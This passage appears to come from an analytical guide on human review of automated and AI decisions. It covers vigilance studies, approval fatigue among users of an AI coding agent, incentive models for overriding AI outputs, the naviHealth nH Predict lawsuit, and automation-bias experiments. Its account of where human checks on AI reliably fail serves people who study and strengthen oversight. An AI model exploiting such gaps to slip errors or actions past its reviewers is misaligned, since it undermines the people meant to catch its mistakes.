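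People are more likely to miss something rare, even in short tasks with no time limit. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped searching sooner. This is a problem for supervising good automated systems, because reviewers get less practice finding errors as a system makes fewer of them.

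Competing tasks also make a reviewer more likely to miss errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33 percent of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it kept changing. Researchers call such inadequate checking complacency, although the term is a little unfair to people occupied with other tasks. The effect disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch. A reviewer who also has to answer the telephone is therefore likely to miss more errors than the time allowance suggests.

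Interruptions take time as well as attention. If a case needs ten minutes and two calls each add two minutes because the reviewer has to find their place again, the case takes 14 minutes, and the reviewer can finish only about 70 percent as many cases in a day. Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave more than 4,000 doses of medicine. Each interruption was associated with an increase of about 13 percent in clinical errors. Busy wards may produce both interruptions and errors, so the interruptions may not have caused the whole increase.

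These experiments used dials, pictures and engine gauges, and checking a written decision is different. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes more recent workshops with a closer task. Four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake they thought the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline marks.

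That is sensible when there is too little time, provided the reviewers know where the system tends to fail. If they are wrong, they will systematically skip the answers that contain errors. The researchers studied how people experienced the work, so the workshops are better evidence about motivation than about how many bad marks got through. They suggest that long, monotonous checking discourages the experts an organisation relies on.

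### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

Users of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, face a similar stream of small decisions. An agent that writes software may ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests. One reason it gave for letting software make some of the decisions was "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

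Like any high approval rate, this one does not prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. Nor do the refusals prove care, because a user may reject a safe command that is not what they wanted. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses 70 of the 1,000 could still approve the dangerous one, while a user who refuses only the dangerous one would make no mistakes and have an approval rate of 99.9 percent. To tell these users apart, a developer would need to know which requests were dangerous and whether each user approved them. It would also help to know how long users took to click, especially for long commands that nobody could have read in a second.

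Many users stop answering individual requests. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Stepping in when something looks wrong may be a better use of their attention than clicking "approve". But someone who watches a mostly reliable agent for an occasional mistake has much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers, and may get worse at it as the session goes on.

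## Checking what disagreement costs the reviewer

A reviewer may have the power to reject an automated output and enough time to examine it, and still be worse off if she rejects it. Checking takes effort, an override may require a form, and a mistaken override may count against her at her next appraisal. Accepting the output involves no extra work and no immediate penalty. An investigator therefore needs to know what happens to the reviewer personally after each choice.

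### When accepting pays better than being right

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can either accept an output or decide the case alone. The choice depends on five quantities:

- P(AI), the chance that the output is correct
- P(human), the chance that the reviewer is correct if she decides alone
- g, her reward for a correct result
- b, her penalty for a wrong one
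- e, the cost to her of the effort of deciding alone

Accepting is worth P(AI) × g − (1 − P(AI)) × b to her on average. Deciding alone is worth P(human) × g − (1 − P(human)) × b − e. She does at least as well by accepting when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − e/(g + b)

Suppose the reviewer would be right 90 percent of the time and the system is right 80 percent. If g and b are both 1 and e is 0.3, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.3/2, or 0.75. The system's accuracy is above the threshold, so she accepts its decisions, which is worth 0.6 to her, compared with 0.5 for deciding alone. Over 100 cases, the people affected get 20 wrong results instead of 10.

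This reviewer knows exactly how accurate the system is and that her own judgement is more accurate, so training her to be more sceptical would change nothing.

High stakes should reduce the problem only when they are high for the reviewer, because a larger g + b makes the effort matter less. Both g and b measure what she gains or loses, which may have little to do with what happens to the patient or claimant. If she rarely hears about her mistakes and nobody rewards her for good decisions, g and b might each be only 0.2. The threshold then drops to 0.15, and she does better by accepting outputs that are usually wrong.

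Disagreeing with an automated decision takes effort, so deferring to it sometimes makes sense for everyone. Few people would want an official to spend an hour preventing a one-dollar error. Deferring does harm when the reviewer has much less at stake than the person whose case is being decided.

### Adding a penalty for being wrong alone

In Holstein and colleagues' model, a wrong result costs the reviewer the same whether she accepted it or reached it herself. Many workplaces treat the second mistake more harshly. A simple extension of the model adds an extra penalty, k, for a wrong override. Deciding alone then loses a further (1 − P(human)) × k on average, and the reviewer accepts when:

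P(AI) ≥ P(human) − [e + (1 − P(human)) × k]/(g + b)

With k = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. This slightly overstates the effect, because a reviewer who decides alone and makes the same mistake as the system has not overridden it. For a yes-or-no decision in which the two err independently, the threshold would be about 0.68.

Some costs apply even to a correct override, such as the time spent justifying it. Call this cost w, and consider a reviewer who has already examined a yes-or-no case and thinks the output is wrong. If q is how sure she is, overriding pays only when:

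(2q − 1) × (g + b) > w + (1 − q) × k

Without the form or the penalty for a wrong override, the reviewer should override whenever she is more than 50 percent sure the output is wrong. A form that costs her 0.3 raises that threshold to 57.5 percent, and adding a penalty of 2 for a wrong override raises it to about 72 percent. If w is larger than g + b, she should accept even an output she knows is wrong.

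### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct decisions that people reach alone. The bonus has to equal e divided by P(human) to cancel the effect of effort, because the reviewer gets it only when she is right. In the first example that would be 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

The researchers tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, recruited online and divided into three equal groups. Each person had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed an AI system's answer and how confident it was. Participants could accept that answer or move to another screen, where it no longer appeared, and choose for themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. Participants could earn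 up to £1.80 on top of a fixed fee.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p for deciding alone | 3p, plus 6p for deciding alone when the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
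| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to decide alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, so pay clearly affects deference. It is less certain that the bonuses improved the decisions. The flat bonus encouraged people to pretend to decide alone, and some participants said they agreed with the AI but chose the longer route for the money. People who did decide alone could also have reached the AI's answer, so the 45.4 percent is an upper limit on how often people pretended.

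The targeted bonus did better, mainly on the photographs where human judgment was most useful. But the overall gain was one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is ordinarily far too small to detect with groups of 60. The paper reports the gain as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants whose results were more precise. People in this group also found the task more demanding and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives roughly 15 correct answers each, compared with 16 under standard pay, so an employer with a backlog might well prefer the standard scheme.

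The experiment changed only the pay, and the stakes were a few pence. Nobody risked a reprimand for disagreeing with the AI. To copy the targeted bonus, an organisation would also need a system whose stated confidence matched its accuracy.

### Forms, quotas and deviation reports

Each cost in the model corresponds to one that reviewers face at work. A form required only for overrides is an example of w. New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, in force since 2017, requires judges to explain in the release order why they departed from a pretrial risk assessment's recommendation, but not why they followed it. This rule discourages arbitrary departures and gives the defendant something to challenge, but it also makes agreement the quicker choice at the end of a long list of hearings.

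Requiring reasons for accepting a decision as well as for disagreeing with it would remove the difference in effort, but it would add work to every case, and busy reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Requiring reasons for a random selection of acceptances would add less work. Reviewers would still have to be ready to justify any acceptance, because they would not know in advance which ones would be selected.

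Quotas raise e, because time spent on one case leaves less for the others. When Holstein and colleagues set their rates of pay, they assumed that a participant deciding alone would take 20 seconds per photograph, and so would finish 15 in five minutes and get about half of them right. A participant who accepted everything could finish all 30, also getting half of them right. Under standard pay, the first would earn 45p and the second 90p. A caseworker whose manager counts only closed files faces the same choice, even on a fixed salary. Financial targets can add to the pressure, as they did in Robodebt, which had savings targets, and in the Netherlands, where recovered money funded the fraud checks.

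Managers may also track how often each reviewer departs from the system, and for a legitimate reason: someone who overrides it far more than her colleagues may be prejudiced or careless. But if they examine only the overrides, they will find only the mistakes reviewers make when they disagree with the system, and a reviewer who accepts every output will never be flagged, however many errors she lets through.

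An investigator should ask for the appraisal criteria, the bonus scheme and any report that ranks staff by how often they depart from the system's recommendations, then time how long it takes to enter an override and an acceptance. The investigator can also find the last few people who often overrode the system and ask what happened to them. Their colleagues will know, and will have drawn conclusions about whether to override it themselves.

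### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group owns the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, the program through which private companies provide federal health benefits, mainly to older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' nursing home stays after they leave hospital. Software called nH Predict compares each patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors.

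*Denied by AI*, a summary by the health news outlet STAT of its own investigation, describes a naviHealth target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. Employees who did not stick closely to the projections risked dismissal. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the target narrowed from 3 percent in 2022 to 1 percent in 2023. The same report mentions a case manager named Lynch, who told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. Because she gave two reasons, her case is weaker evidence about the target than the internal documents STAT obtained.

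A 1 percent target leaves very little room. On a predicted stay of 16.6 days, it allows a difference of about four hours, compared with about 12 hours at 3 percent. Averaging over many patients would allow more variation, but not much. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. The target allows her 3.4 days of difference across the group. If one patient needs five extra days, she misses the target unless someone else goes home early.

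In the extended model, this target penalizes the coordinator for disagreeing even when she is right. If missing it could get her fired, that penalty, w, may easily exceed everything else she stands to gain or lose on a case. Meanwhile, she ran little risk of being found out if she accepted a wrong prediction. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that about 90 percent of those appeals succeeded (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The "90 percent error rate" often attributed to the algorithm comes from the second figure, which, like the review figures for Australian aged care, covers only decisions that someone challenged.

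The target could also make the predictions look more accurate than they were. If coverage ends near the predicted date, many patients will leave around then whether or not they have recovered, and their recorded stays will match the predictions.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. In 2023 a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In its 2026 court filing, the company described the software as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care and schedule reviews. It said that only medical directors deny care, and that they do so after examining the individual case, without relying on nH Predict. It also offered documents to show that the directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they deny.

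This reply does not fully answer the reporting, which is mainly about pressure on the coordinators. A coordinator who cannot deny care can still decide whether to approve another week or send the case to a doctor who can refuse it. The company itself says she may also use the prediction when choosing the date of that review.

There is also some evidence about the doctors. Ross and Herman, who reported the investigation for STAT, describe a naviHealth medical director who cited the prediction of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient named Walter no longer qualified for coverage. The denial came two days later. Her insurer was another company that had hired naviHealth, and the doctor may have cited the number without relying on it. Still, the prediction had reached the person who was supposed to judge her case independently.

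Patients' families sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company deliberately used the 1 percent target to limit its employees' discretion, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the projections.

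In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company argued that the coordinators' performance records were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) rejected this argument in March and required UnitedHealth to hand over performance, pay and discipline records going back to November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records should show whether the incentives changed when it adopted the software.

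The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using a new contractor, naviHealth, and the nH Predict software. The contractor had its own staff and procedures and started at the same time as the software, so the increase alone cannot show which of them caused it.

No court has yet decided whether the software took the doctors' place. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may move. At a hearing on 1 September, she extended an earlier deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). She also allowed UnitedHealth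 to add a defence under the federal filed rate doctrine (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026), which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a federal regulator.

### Why following the system feels safer

Even with no target to meet or form to fill in, a reviewer may worry about having to explain a mistake. If she followed the system, she can point to the procedure, the supplier and the colleagues who would have done the same. If she wrongly overrode it, she can cite only her own judgment, and others can see that the system had given her the correct answer.

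In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73 percent did when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient, which was not reliably different from the result without AI.

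The extra 17 points are close to what k represents. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but more people held it against him when he had departed from a correct output. Half the participants still blamed him when the AI system had agreed with him, so following the system gave him little protection. The participants were members of the public reading a short description, whereas a real jury would hear experts from both sides. Reviewers may also fear their managers more than a court, and managers may react differently.

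### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer or operator who goes along with an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this role after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

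Elish drew the idea from histories of accidents and their press coverage. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut and made the wrong decisions. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases, much of the public discussion focused on human error, although designers and managers had shaped the situations in which people made those errors.

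A reviewer's employer may penalise her for disagreeing with the system in ordinary cases, while outsiders may blame her after a disaster for having agreed with it. The pressure to agree is likely to influence her daily work more, because appraisals come every year and most reviewers never face a public inquiry.

Elish's account relies on a few well-known accidents, which can show that the nearest person sometimes gets the blame, but not how often. Blame may also go elsewhere. The public findings on Robodebt named senior officials, and in the National Endowment for the Humanities case the government's lawyers tried to blame ChatGPT.

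Sometimes the operator also deserves part of the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one and switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's idea would predict that outcome, but Vasquez also had a working brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. McDonald had no comparable way to stop the grant cancellations.

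Protecting reviewers from all blame would lead them to accept even weaker outputs. In the first example, removing the penalty for wrong results lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.60. An employer who wants independent judgment should keep some penalty for careless decisions but remove the extra one for disagreeing. The employer should judge reviewers on how well they examined the case, and treat a careful override that turns out wrong no more harshly than a careful acceptance that turns out wrong.

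## Checking how far reviewers defer to the system

A reviewer who has the power and time to disagree, and nothing to fear from doing so, may still approve a wrong output because she trusts it more than her own judgment. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, first with pilots and more recently with doctors, officials and members of the public. Their findings conflict, partly because people can agree with a wrong output for different reasons.

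### Three ways to approve the same mistake

Suppose a computer wrongly flags a benefit claimant for undeclared income, and an officer approves the flag. The file may contain nothing unusual, and she may know that such flags are right 98 times in 100, which is better than she could do alone. Or the file may include a bank statement that she never opened. Or she may have read the statement, seen that the money was a loan, and decided that the computer must have information she did not.

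Relying on a flag with a good record is reasonable, even though it will sometimes lead to a mistake. An officer shows automation bias if she leaves the statement unopened, or if she reads it but discounts what it says in favor of the flag. In the first case she needs a reason to open it, and in the second she needs grounds for trusting what she read.

Researchers often sort errors differently, by what the person did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer makes the same commission error whether or not she read the bank statement. Omission errors are harder to find in an office, since nobody has a reason to reopen a file that the system passed.

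The early experiments took place in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some students a computer that monitored a simulated flight and had others watch the gauges without one. Students with the computer missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for the others. They also followed its wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted the computer and the students knew the gauges were always right.

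In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots responded to a false engine-fire warning by shutting down the engine, although the other instruments were normal. Most of them later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. An investigator should therefore be careful with interviews, because a reviewer can sincerely describe checks that did not happen. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence, though it doesn't record what she concluded from them.

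### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training reviewers in the weaknesses of AI does not reliably stop them from deferring to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

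Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

An earlier experiment on mammograms found a bigger gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82 and 46 percent of the time. These drops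 somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the help that radiologists got from correct ones.

To separate the two, researchers need to know what people would have answered unaided. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides this for 46 physicians, who gave 736 answers both with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the model. Answers that improved outnumbered those that got worse by nearly five to one, which works out to roughly 110 against 22.

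The researchers also looked at the cases where the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct advice 64.3 percent of the time. Those who were right at first resisted its wrong advice 64.6 percent of the time, which means they gave up a correct answer in about a third of these cases. A hospital could reasonably welcome the overall gain, but if the law relies on physicians to catch the model's errors, losing about a third of their correct objections is a serious weakness.

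### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over a defined task, as when using a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning.

The researchers tested the idea with seven puzzles of a type that has a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

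| | Worked alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Its answer followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers on all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8 percent figure is a poor measure of surrender to the chatbot, because the puzzles have a tempting wrong answer that people often reach without help. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. Someone who worked through the puzzle, settled on the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having followed it.

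The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence because it measures the effect of the wrong advice. Those averages include puzzles for which people didn't open the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference when unopened, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles for which people consulted it.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. A reviewer's confidence in an approval is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

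Advice can also discourage people from admitting they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. In an office, saying "I don't know" often means sending a case to someone better placed to decide it, so a confident output could keep some hard cases from reaching a specialist.

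Some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender may have been reasonable reliance on a source that had been accurate in the past. Outside the laboratory, chatbots usually solve such puzzles correctly, and nobody had told the participants that this one would fail half the time. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

### Officials who did not simply follow

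Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the great majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. But people do not always fail by deferring too much, and some studies of officials found less deference than the medical trials suggest.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the first two, members of the public saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, gave the same result, so it does not support the idea that a computer's score made officials in the childcare benefits scandal harsher than a colleague's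 opinion would have.

The Dutch experiments and the medical trials conflict less than they may seem to. The trials compared good advice with bad, while the experiments compared a machine with a human adviser. Even if people followed bad advice from both equally often, an investigator would still need to worry about how often they followed the machine's.

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave calls about possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance of later events such as a child's removal from home. Call workers decided whether to open an investigation, but needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-risk cases without one. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some of the data behind the scores to be miscalculated, so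 De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

The workers had not ignored the tool. Among the cases that it would have placed in the highest-risk group, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before its introduction to 71 percent afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly:

- They investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the screen marked as highest-risk, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake.
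- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent when the true score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest.
- Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of those underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same range.

The visits provide evidence, independent of the tool, that supports the call workers' judgment. The workers had more trouble catching overestimates. More than half of the mistaken highest-risk labels still led to an investigation, although some of those families may have needed one for reasons the score did not cover.

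The call workers also had unusual advantages. They could hear the allegation and look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong, since they could simply judge the call on what they knew. The fault also showed up in data they could check. If the records had been right but the model had weighted them wrongly, the workers would have had no false entry to find.

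American judges often depart from risk scores. Some of the scores' promoters expected a large and lasting fall in the number of defendants held before trial. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the fall was much smaller or did not happen, at least partly because judges varied so widely in how closely they followed the scores. In Maryland, where human mistakes led to wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too severe.

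Refusing good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of its advantage. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

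### What makes people defer more or less

The mammogram experiment showed that expertise reduces deference to bad advice, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images with bad advice wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Cadets were less likely to change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI or a human analyst, however confident the adviser was. Their training may explain this, but the researchers did not test it. Changing fewer answers is not necessarily better, since a cadet who ignores all advice will miss the good advice too.

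An investigator should not rely on a training certificate as proof that reviewers will resist wrong advice. Doctors in Pakistan who took the 20-hour course still deferred enough for wrong advice to do considerable harm. The course may have reduced their deference, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. An investigator should also ask whether reviewers can still do the task without the system, because someone who has only ever worked with the output on the screen has little to compare it with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

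Time pressure has inconsistent effects on how far people defer to a system. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people working without the chatbot, accuracy was 33 percent with the time limit and 47 percent without it. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers at almost the same rate, 72 percent with the limit and 75 percent without. When Shaw and Nave combined their experiments and looked only at the chatbot's wrong answers, the limit made people more likely to adopt them rather than correct them, though the size of this effect was very uncertain. Time pressure may do harm mainly by keeping people from thinking well, whether or not they then consult a machine.

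People also learn from a system's visible record. In the mammogram study, ten correct ratings were meant to build trust before the wrong ones began. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that repeatedly seeing an algorithm make the same mistake can lead people to use it less. Shaw and Nave's third experiment paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones.

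That combination is rare and valuable because people became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. In Holstein and colleagues' study, bonuses changed how often people accepted an AI's answers but barely improved their overall accuracy, so feedback may matter more. Few offices give reviewers this feedback, and when a claimant is wrongly refused and gives up, the reviewer never learns of the mistake.

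Committing to an answer before seeing the system's output can also protect reviewers' judgment, but it can make them defend that answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

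How far people defer to an adviser depends on the adviser's confidence as well as on whether it is a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, people changed their answers least often for a human analyst who expressed low confidence. In the wider public sample, answers changed more often when the adviser was highly confident. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), expecting to account for a decision reduces automation bias because people examine the decision more thoroughly and take in more information.

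### What explanations do and do not achieve

Organisations often add an explanation to the system's output, hoping it will help reviewers spot faulty reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that research conflicts on whether this works. Some of the confusion comes from treating more agreement with the system, or less, as an improvement in itself.

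Suppose that a system gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p. A reviewer accepts a share x of its correct outputs and has a catch rate of y, meaning that she corrects that share of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is:

px + (1 − p)y

Accepting everything would give an accuracy of p. She improves on that only if:

y > (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

If the system is right 75 percent of the time and a reviewer rejects 10 percent of its correct outputs, she must catch more than 30 percent of its errors to do more good than harm. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who rejects 10 percent of its correct outputs does more harm than good even if she catches every error. If she rejects only 2 percent of them, she must still catch more than 38 percent of the errors to help.

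Suppose that an explanation makes a reviewer accept 90 percent of all outputs instead of 70 percent, without helping her tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. With the system that is right 75 percent of the time, her accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent, so the explanation appears to work even though it only made her accept more outputs. With a system that is right only 40 percent of the time, the same explanation lowers her accuracy from 46 to 42 percent.

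*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment with a system that was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers varied how detailed the advice was and whether it came with a plain-language explanation. These changes affected how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice.

Citations can persuade reviewers in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 34 percent of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77 percent when it had one. But physicians who had been right adopted wrong advice 8 percent of the time without a citation and 65 percent with one. The gap between accepting good and bad advice was therefore 26 points without citations and 12 with them. Advice with and without citations may have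 concerned different questions, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. Still, an organisation should not assume that a reviewer has read a source because the screen displays it.

An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against independent evidence. She can check "undeclared income of $4,000 in March" against the March bank statement, but "high risk based on several financial factors" gives her nothing specific to look up. Even when she can check a summary, its neatness may discourage her from opening the original record. The Allegheny tool displayed neither its reasons nor the data behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data might have exposed the fault, or might have led call workers to trust a false summary and stop looking up the records.

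### When people accept only what they already believed

Selective deference, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, means following advice that fits a stereotype and questioning advice that does not. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

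The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently brought down the government, had made officials more aware of discrimination. The officials may also have recognised the purpose of the experiment, or they may never have been as selective as the public. The evidence that officials defer selectively is therefore weaker than its frequent mention suggests.

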